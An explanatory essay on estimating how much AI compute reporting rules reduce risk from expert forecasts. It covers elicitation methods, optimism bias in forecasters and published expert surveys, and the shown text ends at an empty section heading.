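# Bounding the effect of a policy from expert estimates when bias and dependence are unresolved

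## Policy effects, expert estimates and bounds

Bounding a policy's effect means finding the lowest and highest benefit it could have, given some evidence and a stated set of assumptions. Analysts use bounds when the evidence does not settle on a single number, as is common with policies that nobody has yet seen in operation. With no outcomes to measure, a government or research group asks experts how much the policy would help. Their answers may all be biased in the same direction or rest on the same few reports. Averaging the answers does not remove the errors they share. Bounds can allow for these errors explicitly, provided someone states how large they might be.

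Compute reporting is one such policy. It is a legal duty to notify a government of AI training runs or models above a threshold of computation, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Supporters expect that a government can act sooner when something goes wrong if it knows who is training the largest models. For now, estimates of how much harm the duty prevents rely on expert judgement.

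### What a policy effect is

A policy effect is the difference between an outcome with the policy and the same outcome without it. Only one of the two happens, so evaluators compare it with a counterfactual, which the UK Government's *Test and Learn* defines as a proxy for what would have happened without the policy. The proxy is usually a group or period that the policy did not cover. A change after a law passes does not show that the law caused it, because the change might have happened anyway. A policy can also have helped even though a risk rose after it took effect, if the risk would otherwise have risen further.

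Suppose the probability of a serious AI incident in a given year is 2% without a policy and 1.8% with it. The absolute reduction is 0.2 percentage points. The relative reduction, the share of the risk that the policy removes, is 0.2 divided by 2, or 10%. If the risk without the policy were 20%, the same relative reduction would lower it to 18%, and the absolute reduction would be ten times as large. A policy that increases the risk has a negative relative reduction.

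Similar absolute reductions in risk can be quite different relative reductions, as one expert panel shows. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts for the probability of catastrophic harm within five years, first under business as usual and then with "pragmatic mitigations" in place. With mitigations, the panel's average fell by about 10 percentage points both for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, to 12%, and for competitive races between developers, to 7%. That is a reduction of a little under half for the first risk and nearly three fifths for the second.

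For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. In a scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza, the median estimate was 1.25%. With safeguards on the AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, the median fell to 0.4%. This reduction is 0.85 percentage points, or 68% in relative terms, though a ratio of two medians may not equal the reduction the typical expert expected.

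Relative reductions are useful when experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Two people who put the yearly risk at 0.1% and 10% can still agree that compute reporting would remove a tenth of it. That tenth is 0.01 percentage points for the first person and 1 percentage point for the second, so a decision about the policy also has to consider the starting risk.

### Why compute reporting has no outcome data

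These policies have a short record. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) dates the American executive order that imposed reporting requirements to October 2023, and the US government has since revoked it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the European Union's threshold rule is in force.

A longer record would not help much, because the harms at issue are rare. In the earlier example, where the policy lowers the risk from 2% to 1.8%, the expected number of incidents over fifty years is 1 without the policy and 0.9 with it. With the usual 5% false-positive rate and 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the standard sample-size formula for comparing two proportions gives about 73,000 years of observation with the policy and as many without. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the central guidance on evaluation for British departments, warns generally that with a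 small sample and a small effect, evaluators may miss a real benefit or find one that does not exist. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) judged AI incident reports too scarce for robust quantitative analysis.

There is also no untreated group. A reporting law covers every developer in its jurisdiction from the same day, and a model trained in one country can do damage in another, so no country serves as a clean comparison. Comparing models just above the threshold with models just below it would require many models near the threshold, and chance would have to decide which side of it each one fell on. Very few models are large enough to come near it, and developers can choose their side. *Beyond Training* lists four techniques for building a highly capable model while staying under a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and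 reusing components of existing ones. An evaluator also could not be sure which developers had complied, because no current regime has an independent technical means of checking that reported figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run.

Two other methods remain, but neither gives a numerical estimate here. Where no comparison group exists, the UK Government recommends theory-based evaluation, which traces the causal chain from a policy to its supposed results. This can support a claim that the policy contributed to a change, but it does not give a precise effect size. Engineers can sometimes calculate a safety measure's effect from a machine's design, but this is not possible for advanced AI because developers have no complete blueprint of a system's internal logic (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*).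 Any figure for the effect of compute reporting therefore has to come from expert judgment.

### How experts give estimates

An elicited estimate is a number, usually with an interval, that an expert gives under a set procedure. The procedure is meant to reduce known errors in unaided judgement, such as anchoring on the first figure one meets or mistaking what is easy to imagine for what is likely. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes five procedures common in health research, two of which also appear in work on AI.

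In a Delphi study the experts answer alone, the organisers send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, and the experts answer again. Older versions repeat this until the panel reaches consensus, which researchers have defined as anywhere from 51% to 80% agreement, according to Soares and colleagues. A version from the European Food Safety Authority instead stops after a fixed number of rounds and combines the final answers mathematically. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, showing the experts charts of the panel's answers and the written reasons for them. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three.

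The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi method whose name stands for its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Experts first study the question and give private estimates. They then see one another's estimates, without names, and discuss them with a facilitator. The facilitator tries to clear up misunderstandings and test the reasoning, without pressing the experts to agree. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the organisers average these second estimates.

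Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol with 76 participants on questions about the Great Barrier Reef whose answers would be known within months. One question was about the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a particular reef. One participant first wrote 60, which an average taken before the discussion would have included, but changed it to 0.6 during the discussion. The survey later found 0.14.

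For each quantity the experts answer four questions. What is the lowest plausible value? What is the highest? What is your best estimate? How confident are you that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values? Because experts pick their own confidence levels, the organisers then rescale the intervals to a common one. If $b$ is the best estimate, $l$ the lowest value and $m$ the stated confidence, the lower end at confidence $j$ becomes

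$$b-(b-l)\times\frac{j}{m}$$

and the upper end moves outward by the same rule. An expert who answers 20, with a range from 12 to 30 and 60% confidence, thus ends up with a 90% interval from 8 to 35. The rule is a convenience, and experts can overrule it in the second round. Hemming and colleagues cut the rescaled intervals off at zero where a negative number made no sense. A relative reduction has no such floor, since a policy can raise a risk.

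Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert's 90% intervals contain the true value nine times in ten. Hemming and colleagues used 80% intervals for the reef questions. In the first round, these contained the true value about 69% of the time. After discussion, the groups' averaged intervals contained it about 77% of the time. The study had no control group, so part of that gain may come from asking people twice.

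The central estimate is ambiguous because the IDEA questions don't specify whether a "best estimate" is the most likely value, the middle value or the average of the values an expert thinks possible. These differ when the expert's belief is lopsided. For example, an expert who thinks a policy will probably achieve little but might achieve a great deal has an average well above the most likely value.

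### Eight invented estimates

Suppose eight experts, A to H, estimate the relative reduction that compute reporting causes in the yearly probability of a serious AI incident. The experts and their figures are invented. Each central estimate is a median, so the expert thinks the true value is equally likely to lie above or below it, and each 90% interval leaves a 5% chance on each side.

| Expert | Central estimate (%) | 90% interval (%) |
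|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 to 5 |
| B | 4 | 1 to 9 |
| C | 5 | 0 to 12 |
| D | 8 | 3 to 15 |
| E | 10 | 4 to 18 |
| F | 12 | 5 to 20 |
| G | 15 | 6 to 28 |
| H | 24 | 10 to 40 |

The central estimates have a mean of 10, a median of 9 and a standard deviation of 7.1, which measures how far they typically lie from the mean.

### Four ranges that are easy to confuse

Expert E's interval of 4% to 18% expresses E's uncertainty about how much of the risk compute reporting removes, not variation in the effect from year to year. Murray and colleagues make the same distinction about the intervals they collect. E's interval also gives no information about the other seven experts. The intervals from A and H do not overlap, so at least one of them must miss the true value.

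The experts' estimates range from 2 to 24, and some of this disagreement comes from the question. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different packages of policies. If A pictures a form that nobody reads and H pictures a well-staffed inspectorate, they could agree on every fact about AI and still give very different numbers. A narrow spread would not prove the estimates accurate, because all eight experts could be making the same mistake.

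A confidence interval for the panel's average belief shows how much that average might have differed if the organisers had recruited other experts of the same kind. Saeri and colleagues report an average probability of 21.5% for catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities under business as usual, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. They obtained the interval by bootstrapping, which means redrawing experts at random from the panel many times and recomputing the average each time. Readers can easily mistake such an interval for a range within which the real risk lies, but the researchers caution that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". With enough experts, the interval would become very narrow but could still be far from the real risk.

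A bound on the true effect is the lowest or highest policy effect compatible with the estimates and the stated assumptions. Those assumptions include how far the whole panel might be off, which cannot be determined by recruiting more experts of the same kind. Two analysts who make different assumptions can therefore correctly calculate different bounds from the same eight estimates, and a bound cannot be interpreted without its assumptions. Econometricians use the term partial identification for cases where data and assumptions restrict a quantity to a set of values but do not determine which one is right.

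### Random error, bias and dependence

Random error pushes some estimates up and others down, so that much of it cancels in an average.

Bias is error in the same direction, so averaging more estimates does not reduce it. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, says the same of clinical studies: the results of a biased study will still be wrong on average, however many times it is repeated. In policy estimates, the main suspected bias is optimism bias, a tendency to overestimate a policy's benefit. Soares and colleagues list overestimating good outcomes among the distortions that can affect experts even without a declared conflict of interest.

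Experts' errors are dependent when knowing one expert's error helps predict another's. If D, E and F all took their figures from the same report, a flaw in that report shifts all three estimates together, and the panel provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. In the reef study, Hemming and colleagues pooled the estimates of all 58 people who had stayed for both rounds, and the pooled estimates were no more accurate than those of a typical group of five to nine. Errors shared by the participants would produce that pattern, but the comparison does not show whether they came from bias or from dependence.

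## What experts have said about compute reporting and similar AI rules

Unlike the eight invented experts, real panels have mostly said whether they approve of a rule, think it workable, or expect a government to adopt it. Only a few have estimated how much risk a rule would remove, and those estimates concern rules other than compute reporting. How well they apply to compute reporting depends on what a reporting duty requires and how it might prevent harm.

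### What reporting rules require

The American order of 2023 covered companies that trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, according to *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of $10^{25}$, a tenth of that, to identify general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The models above the European threshold in mid-2024 probably included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 405B, according to *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024).

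The American order, Executive Order 14110, required these companies to report their training plans, protections against theft of the model, and safety test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, which still applies, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or the company learns that it will.

California and New York each enacted a law on advanced AI in 2025 that also uses a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, but mainly to decide which developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Unlike an incident report, a compute report can reach the government before the model exists.

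Uuk and colleagues asked experts about pre-registration, in which a developer tells a government body about a large training run in advance. The notice could describe the model's architecture, the amount of compute, the choice of data, the training methods and the developer's plans for managing risk. Officials would learn much more from this than from a bare notice that a model has crossed a threshold.

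### How a report could prevent harm

A notice prevents harm only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose a developer tells a government in March that it will start a training run of $3\times10^{26}$ operations in May. An official sees from the notice that the developer does not plan to test whether the model helps people make biological weapons, and asks for such tests. In September the tests reveal a serious problem, and the developer fixes it before releasing the model in October. The reporting duty caused the fix only if the developer would not have run the tests anyway.

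A reporting duty can avert a disaster only if the developer files the report, an official notices the danger, and someone with the power to act does so in time. The chance that a report averts a given disaster therefore cannot exceed the chance of the least likely of these steps.

Experts have pointed to weaknesses at each step. Some dangerous models may fall below the threshold, in which case their developers have nothing to file. Schuett and colleagues ran a public consultation alongside their survey, and 25 of its 45 participants called training compute an imperfect proxy for risk. One participant warned that a low threshold would cover too many models, while a high one would have no practical effect.

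One expert surveyed by Uuk and colleagues said that the danger is also hard to notice, because a description of a training run may not reveal what the finished model will be able to do. Others said that registration may not reduce risk directly unless the government also has powers to enforce or intervene. Several thought that the duty to register would need international enforcement to be effective.

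Some benefits would not depend on any single report. The experts suggested that registration could help governments avoid strategic surprises, improve regulators' knowledge and lay the groundwork for later rules. These effects are hard to quantify. If a regulator learns enough from five years of notices to write a good safety law, it is unclear how much of the law's benefit came from the notices. An expert who is thinking only about next year's risk will also leave that benefit out of their estimate.

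The size of the effect also depends on the harm. Several experts doubted that registration would do much about bias or damage to democratic processes, which smaller models can also cause. A couple thought it was more relevant to existential risks or accidents in a developer's own laboratory.

Reporting could also backfire. One expert worried that if the notices became public, they could set off a race, as developers learned what their competitors were planning. Another feared that a government might abuse what amounted to a "licence to compute". On a related measure, which would have companies disclose to a regulator how they make major decisions, an expert warned that relying on these disclosures could create a false sense of security. Compute reports might have the same effect. The relative reduction from compute reporting could therefore be negative, and an analyst who sets the lower bound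 at zero is assuming that these harms never outweigh the benefits.

### Adoption and feasibility

In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, held a two-day workshop for about 20 forecasters and specialists. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports a median forecast of a 15% chance that reporting of large training runs would be required by 2026. Five or six people answered the typical question.

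Five months after Aldred published that figure, the American order introduced such a requirement. This does not show that 15% was a bad forecast, because events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven, and one outcome is weak evidence of the forecasters' skill. The figure also does not measure whether reporting works, since a forecaster could think a rule useless and still give it a 90% chance of becoming law.

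Workshop participants also saw a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring mutual transparency over large training runs. This forecast bears more directly on the policy's effect because, without some such arrangement, a US reporting requirement would not inform US officials of runs in China.

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes a three-round Delphi study by RAND, an American research organisation. In early 2025, 24 US-based experts considered whether 11 categories of legal and policy measures were desirable and feasible. The panel showed little optimism about most of them, and least about the stricter ones, including mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards. Its two favourites were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Compute reporting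 resembles the favourites in being a form of disclosure, and the stricter measures in being required by law.

By the last round, the experts had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. They may have learned from one another's reasons. A few confident sceptics may also have persuaded the rest, in which case the final answers contain less independent evidence than the first ones.

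A rule with low feasibility can still have a large effect, because the difficulty of getting it through a legislature does not change what it does once in force. But some obstacles reduce both feasibility and effect. For example, a government that cannot find enough technical staff will struggle both to set up a reporting scheme and to use the reports.

### Agreement that a rule would help

Schuett and colleagues asked experts directly about notification. Between September and October 2024, 166 of 379 invited experts rated some or all of 98 statements about thresholds, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Several statements were about what a company should do after exceeding a threshold. The thresholds included amounts of compute, capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do and what safeguards it has, and "red lines", which are capabilities that are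 unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

| Threshold exceeded | Company should notify an independent public body | Company should notify the government |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Capability | 1.16 | 1.04 |
| Red line | 1.35 | 1.26 |

The experts favoured notification in every case, but least when compute was the trigger. Their doubts seem to have been about compute as a measure. The statement that some thresholds should use training compute scored only 0.28, and answers to it varied more than for any other statement in the survey. The experts agreed much more strongly, at 1.20, that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk.

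These averages depended on who was on the panel. Participants from the private sector averaged −0.17 on whether compute thresholds should pick out systems for further scrutiny, while everyone else averaged 0.79. A survey with more people from industry would probably have found less support for the same rule.

Uuk and colleagues came closer to asking about effects in 2024, when they asked 76 experts how strongly they agreed that each of 27 measures would "effectively reduce" four kinds of systemic risk. The experts rated reporting safety incidents and sharing security information highest, with between 70% and 91% considering it effective, depending on the risk. Pre-registration of large training runs was not among the researchers' eight priority measures.

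These percentages are the share of experts who expected some worthwhile effect, and they don't include how large an effect each expert expected. Suppose 90% of a panel thinks one measure would remove 2% of a risk, half the panel thinks another would remove 40%, and the remaining experts in each case expect no effect. Far more experts expect the first measure to work, but its average expected reduction is 1.8%, compared with 20% for the second.

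Uuk and colleagues also told experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. For pre-registration, these assumptions exclude many of the failures that could occur between a report and a response. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may therefore have overestimated the practical impact of some measures.

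Experts' ratings of audits might depend heavily on how the question is worded. Between 62% and 87% of Uuk and colleagues' experts agreed that independent audits before a model's release would be effective, and audits were among the top three measures. But the RAND panel, which considered desirability and feasibility, rated mandatory audits among the least promising categories. The two studies recruited different people, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, an expert could believe both that a good audit would help and that the government is unlikely to organise one.

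### Estimates of how much a rule would reduce risk

In three studies, respondents estimated the probability of an event with and without some policy, so we can calculate a relative reduction. The first three rows of the table show group medians, and the last two show group averages.

| Source | Event | Policy | Without (%) | With (%) | Relative reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldred | AI agents improve themselves | API restrictions | 90 | 67 | 26 |
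| Aldred | AI agents improve themselves | API restrictions and export controls | 90 | 60 | 33 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Large human-caused epidemic, per year | AI safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders | 1.25 | 0.4 | 68 |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, over five years | "Pragmatic mitigations" | 21 | 12 | 43 |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from misaligned AI, over five years | "Pragmatic mitigations" | 17 | 9 | 47 |

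An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another. By spring 2023, programmers had begun to build agents that called a language model repeatedly to work through a task. Participants in the Metaculus workshop considered whether such an agent might rewrite its own surrounding software to become more capable. The API restrictions they considered would block the calls it needed to do so. Self-improvement of this kind is a possible step towards harm, so a 26% reduction in its probability could mean a larger or smaller reduction in harm.

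There is a further problem with reading the 26% as a policy effect. Participants were forecasting what would happen if API restrictions came into force, and a world with those restrictions would probably differ in other ways too. They gave API restrictions a 7% chance by 2027, and the combination of API restrictions and export controls, which would make it illegal for Americans to release powerful models openly, a 5% chance. On these figures, five out of every seven worlds with API restrictions also have export controls. If $x$ is the probability of self-improvement with API restrictions alone, then

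$$\frac{5}{7}\times 60\% + \frac{2}{7}\times x = 67\%$$

which gives an $x$ of about 84.5%. Compared with 90%, that is a relative reduction of only 6%. The workshop's medians come from separate questions and may not fit together this neatly, so 6% is only a rough illustration. But it shows how a conditional forecast can credit one policy with the work of another.

Conditional forecasts can also make a useful policy look harmful, because governments often act after a disaster. Workshop participants put the chance of American limits on training compute by 2025 at 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first and 10% if it did not. Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe was 50%. Out of 100 possible worlds, 20 would then have the limits, and 15 of those (75%) would have had a catastrophe. Of the 80 worlds without limits, 35 (44%) would have had one. Catastrophes would be more common in the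 worlds with limits, even though the limits caused none of them. To estimate the policy's effect, the organisers have to ask experts to compare the same world with and without the policy.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of epidemics, experts estimated the risk with different safeguards in place while the assumed AI capability stayed the same. The safeguards on AI included measures against "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, and a requirement that developers keep the most advanced models' weights private. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) presents the full results.

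The study also gives a baseline risk of 0.3% a year. AI therefore raised the median by 0.95 percentage points, from 0.3% to 1.25%, and the safeguards lowered it by 0.85 points. That reduction is 68% of the whole risk, or 89% of the part that AI had added. Both figures are correct, but if a panel is asked for "the share of AI risk removed", some members could estimate the first and others the second without anyone noticing.

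Three invented experts, whose medians match the real ones, show how far a comparison of medians can stray from what the typical expert believes.

| Expert | Risk without safeguards (%) | Risk with safeguards (%) | Absolute reduction (points) | Relative reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Q | 1.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 20 |
| R | 4.0 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 95 |
| Median | 1.25 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 20 |

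The median estimate falls by 0.85 points, or 68%, with safeguards, but the median of the experts' own reductions is 0.25 points, or 20%. These figures differ because Q gives the median estimate without safeguards and P gives it with them. Calculating each expert's reduction before taking the median avoids this problem, but it requires the individual answers.

Most participants in the study thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so when the institute and its partner SecureBio tested it in spring 2025. The participants who were wrong about AI's abilities could still be right about safeguards. Generalist forecasters also predicted the results of a later laboratory trial more accurately than biosecurity and virology experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How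 Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

Saeri and colleagues surveyed the largest panel, but asked about the least specific policy. Experts expected "pragmatic mitigations" to make each of 24 AI risks less severe. Their estimates of the probability of catastrophe fell most for risks where they had started high. The researchers say this may be because experts consider these risks easier to reduce, because some mitigations are already under way, or because the estimates had more room to fall. Using relative reductions partly corrects for the last possibility, but cannot distinguish between the other two.

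For AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks under business as usual, the 95% interval for the panel's average belief runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. Subtracting the ends of this interval from those of the interval with mitigations would not give a valid range for the effect of mitigations, because the same experts answered under both scenarios. An expert who gives a high probability without mitigations will tend to give a fairly high one with them, and part of that tendency cancels out in the difference. A better method is to calculate each expert's reduction and resample those reductions, though the resulting interval would still describe only what the panel believes on average.

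### The missing estimate for compute reporting

None of these panels estimated how much risk compute reporting would remove by itself. The estimates for other policies are a poor substitute, because screening DNA orders can stop a dangerous order directly, while a compute report has no effect until somebody responds to it. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which mitigations would work, and their experts may not have had reporting in mind.

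An expert's estimate for compute reporting depends on which other rules the expert assumes are in place. Suppose that audits alone would remove 10% of a risk, reporting alone would remove nothing, and the two together would remove 20%, because auditors could use the reports to decide where to look. Adding reporting would then remove a further 10% of the original risk in a country that already has audits, but nothing in a country without them. Knowing that a package included reporting would therefore not help much in estimating the effect of reporting itself, and dividing the 20% equally between the two measures would give the wrong answer for reporting in the country without audits.

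A usable question would have to specify this, along with the threshold, the timing and contents of the report, the recipient's powers, a harm and a period. An organiser could ask: "Suppose that from January 2028 developers must notify a national regulator 60 days before any training run above $10^{26}$ operations, and that the regulator can order safety tests but cannot stop the run. All other laws stay as they are today. By what percentage would this change the probability that an AI system contributes to more than 1,000 deaths in 2029?" Experts should be free to answer that the probability would rise.

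## Are experts too optimistic about policies?

Suppose an organiser asks the eight invented experts a question of this kind, and their answers again average 10%. A sceptic replies that experts nearly always overestimate the effect of a new policy, and that the true figure is probably nearer 5%. A good deal of research on forecasting supports the sceptic. But most of that research concerns behavioural experiments, such as those involving text messages or gym visits, so its relevance to a rule about AI depends on why those forecasters were wrong.

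### Optimism, overconfidence, advocacy and selection

Optimism bias makes an expert's central estimate too high, whereas overconfidence makes the interval around it too narrow. An expert can have one fault without the other. For example, an expert's central estimates might be right on average while their 90% intervals contain the truth for only 60 of 100 questions. An analyst should widen that expert's intervals but not lower the central estimates, which would add a new error. The participants in the reef study were mildly overconfident before their discussion.

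Psychologists also use "overconfidence" more broadly. *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, a survey by Don Moore on the Social Science Prediction Platform, covers overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. People overestimate when they think they did better on a task than they did, and overplace when they wrongly think they did better than others. They are overprecise when they are too sure their answers are right, and this is the fault that makes their intervals too narrow.

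An advocate gives a higher number than he or she believes. A researcher who expects compute reporting to remove 5% of a risk might answer 15%, knowing that a ministry will read the result. Calibration questions, whose answers are known or soon will be, may not detect this. The researcher has no reason to distort an answer about starfish or vaccination rates, so a good score on those questions would not show that the answer about reporting was sincere.

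Selection can raise a panel's average even if every member is sincere. If the organiser recruits through a network that campaigns for compute reporting, and only experts D to H accept, the average rises from 10% to 13.8% without anyone changing an answer. The split between industry and everyone else in the survey by Schuett and colleagues shows how much it can matter who is invited.

Optimism, advocacy and selection all push the average estimate up, and the average alone can't show which of them is present. An analyst who only wants bounds can treat them as one total bias, but the distinction matters when the analyst looks for evidence of its size. For example, forecasts of somebody else's gym experiment are weak evidence of how much campaigners would inflate an estimate for their own proposal.

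### The case for correcting estimates downwards

The sceptic's argument has three premises:

1. Experts overestimate the effects of interventions that researchers go on to test.
2. The overestimate is similar enough from one setting to another to serve as a correction.
3. Experts make the same error about an AI rule that nobody has tested.

If all of these hold, an analyst can measure the bias factor (the expected estimate divided by the true effect) on tested interventions and use it to correct the panel's estimate for compute reporting. A factor of 2 would reduce that estimate from 10% to 5%. Someone can accept that experts overestimate tested interventions and still reject the correction, because the overestimate might vary too much or come from a cause that is absent in AI policy.

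### What happened when researchers checked

The largest collection of checked forecasts comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post a study and invite people to predict its results. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed all 100 projects posted there between 2020 and 2024, which had attracted 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects. On average, forecasters overestimated the effects of the treatments.

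Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but experts in a study's own field did no better than other forecasters. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. Vivalt explained that habitually confident forecasters were less accurate than others, although a given forecaster was, if anything, slightly more accurate when more confident. Giving more weight to the most confident members of a panel could therefore make its average less accurate.

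The forecasts were still informative, since treatments with higher average forecasts tended to have larger effects. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025), a meta-analysis of 104 papers, also found that some ways of combining forecasts picked the better of two policies tested on the same outcome more often than guessing would. So a panel may be able to rank compute reporting against audits even if it overstates the benefit of both.

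*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) gives a clearer view of the size of the error. It reanalyses five studies in which a total of 640 behavioural scientists predicted experimental results. Four of the comparisons give both the forecast effect and the effect that researchers found.

| Effect | Average forecast | Result | Forecast divided by result |
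|---|---|---|---|
| Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people after text messages | 4.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Extra uptake from nudges, in percentage points | 4.98 | 1.61 | 3.1 |
| Loss of effort when payment comes two weeks late, in points scored | 71 | 25 | 2.8 |
| Extra gym visits per week after nudges | 2.5 | about 0.17 | about 15 |

A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a reworded letter. The second row covers trials by two of the largest American "nudge units", which test nudges for public bodies. In the gym study, forecasters expected five extra visits every two weeks, but the average nudge produced one every six weeks.

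Bowen also scored a rule that always predicts no effect. In the flu study, an individual scientist's squared error averaged 64.2, against 4.8 for the rule. Most of the scientists' error was scatter, which averaging over a large panel would remove if the errors were independent. But averaging cannot remove the shared bias, so the squared error would still be at least $2.41^2$, or about 5.8. That is slightly worse than the rule's 4.8, even though the text messages did work. In the gym study, the shared bias accounts for 5.4 of the average squared error of 6.0, so a bigger panel would have helped very little.

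These estimates are uncertain. Only 24 people made the flu forecasts, and the 95% interval for their average overestimate runs from 0.33 to 5.90 vaccinations per hundred. If the true gain was 2.1, the bias factor could be from about 1.2 to 3.8.

Forecasters also overestimated the effect in a trial closer to AI policy, which tested whether access to AI models helped 153 novices complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. The Forecasting Research Institute had collected predictions beforehand. The median forecasts were that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it, a gain of about 15 percentage points. In the trial, 6.6% succeeded without AI and 5.2% with it, a loss of 1.4 points.

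So few participants succeeded that the trial could not rule out a modest benefit. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 6, and the forecast is still well outside it. No single bias factor describes this error, because dividing a forecast gain by a measured loss gives a negative number. The intervention was also a source of danger, so "optimism" is an odd name for the mistake. Like the behavioural scientists, the forecasters expected too much change from the intervention they were asked about.

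Forecasters may remain too optimistic even after they learn of disappointing evidence. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* describes an experiment in which randomly chosen forecasters were told that a pilot of the same intervention had found no effect. They did not lower their forecasts. They may have had good reason, since a small pilot can easily miss a real effect. But their forecasts for the main trial were too optimistic, so somewhat lower ones would have been more accurate.

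This evidence suggests that researchers often overestimate the effects of tested interventions. The forecasts came from several groups of researchers and covered many kinds of intervention, and experienced researchers overestimated too.

### How much the overestimate varies

Vivalt advises funders and policymakers to collect forecasts but "shrink their effect sizes by about 1/2". A revised version of the study by DellaVigna and Vivalt also shows how to build forecasts that are "appropriately shrunk" and give more weight to accurate forecasters. Noisy forecasts can need shrinking even if they are right on average, so the advice to halve them does not imply a bias factor of 2.

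Suppose a panel forecasts effects of 0% and 20% for two policies whose true effects are 5% and 15%. Both pairs average 10%, so the panel has no bias, but its forecasts are too far apart. The best correction moves each forecast halfway towards 10%, which gives the true effects. Halving each forecast would instead give 0% and 10%, each 5 points too low. The right correction therefore depends on a benchmark, such as the average effect of similar policies. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Newsletters* recommend shrinking forecasts "toward realistic benchmarks". Compute reporting lacks such a benchmark because no similar policy has been tested.

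Bowen's comparisons also imply corrections of different sizes. Three of the ratios lie between 2 and 3.1, but the gym study's is about 15, partly because the same error produces a larger ratio when the true effect in the denominator is small. Had the gym nudges produced one extra visit a week, the same error of 2.3 visits would have given a ratio of 3.3. A bias factor measured on interventions that barely work can therefore badly overcorrect the forecast for one that works well.

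Among scientists who forecast the nudge trials, those who had never run such a trial overestimated the average effect by 3.6 percentage points, and those who had run more than five overestimated it by 2.2. If both groups predicted similar trials, their bias factors were about 3.3 and 2.4. The differences between groups could have been due to chance, but even the most experienced group's forecasts were clearly too high.

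Some of the apparent optimism in forecasts may also come from how the question is asked. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, randomly varied how forecasters entered their answers. Most variations made little difference, but people who answered on a slider gave higher forecasts when its range was wider. A panel estimating a relative reduction might therefore give a larger average on a slider from 0% to 100% than on one that stops at 30%.

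Experts sometimes underestimate an effect. Evans and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers handed in "lost" wallets around the world and counted how many came back. Economists predicted that people would return 69% of wallets with no money in them and 66% of those containing about $94. The actual rates were 39% and 66%. The economists were far too optimistic about the wallets without money, and they expected the money to lower the return rate by 3 percentage points when it raised it by 27.

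The bias also varies among forecasters. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, found that AI models' forecasts of effect sizes in economic trials were fairly well calibrated.

Lowering the average forecast would have made it more accurate in most of these studies, but the evidence does not justify a standard correction factor. In the wallet study, a reduction would have made no sense.

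### Cost overruns and the Treasury's corrections

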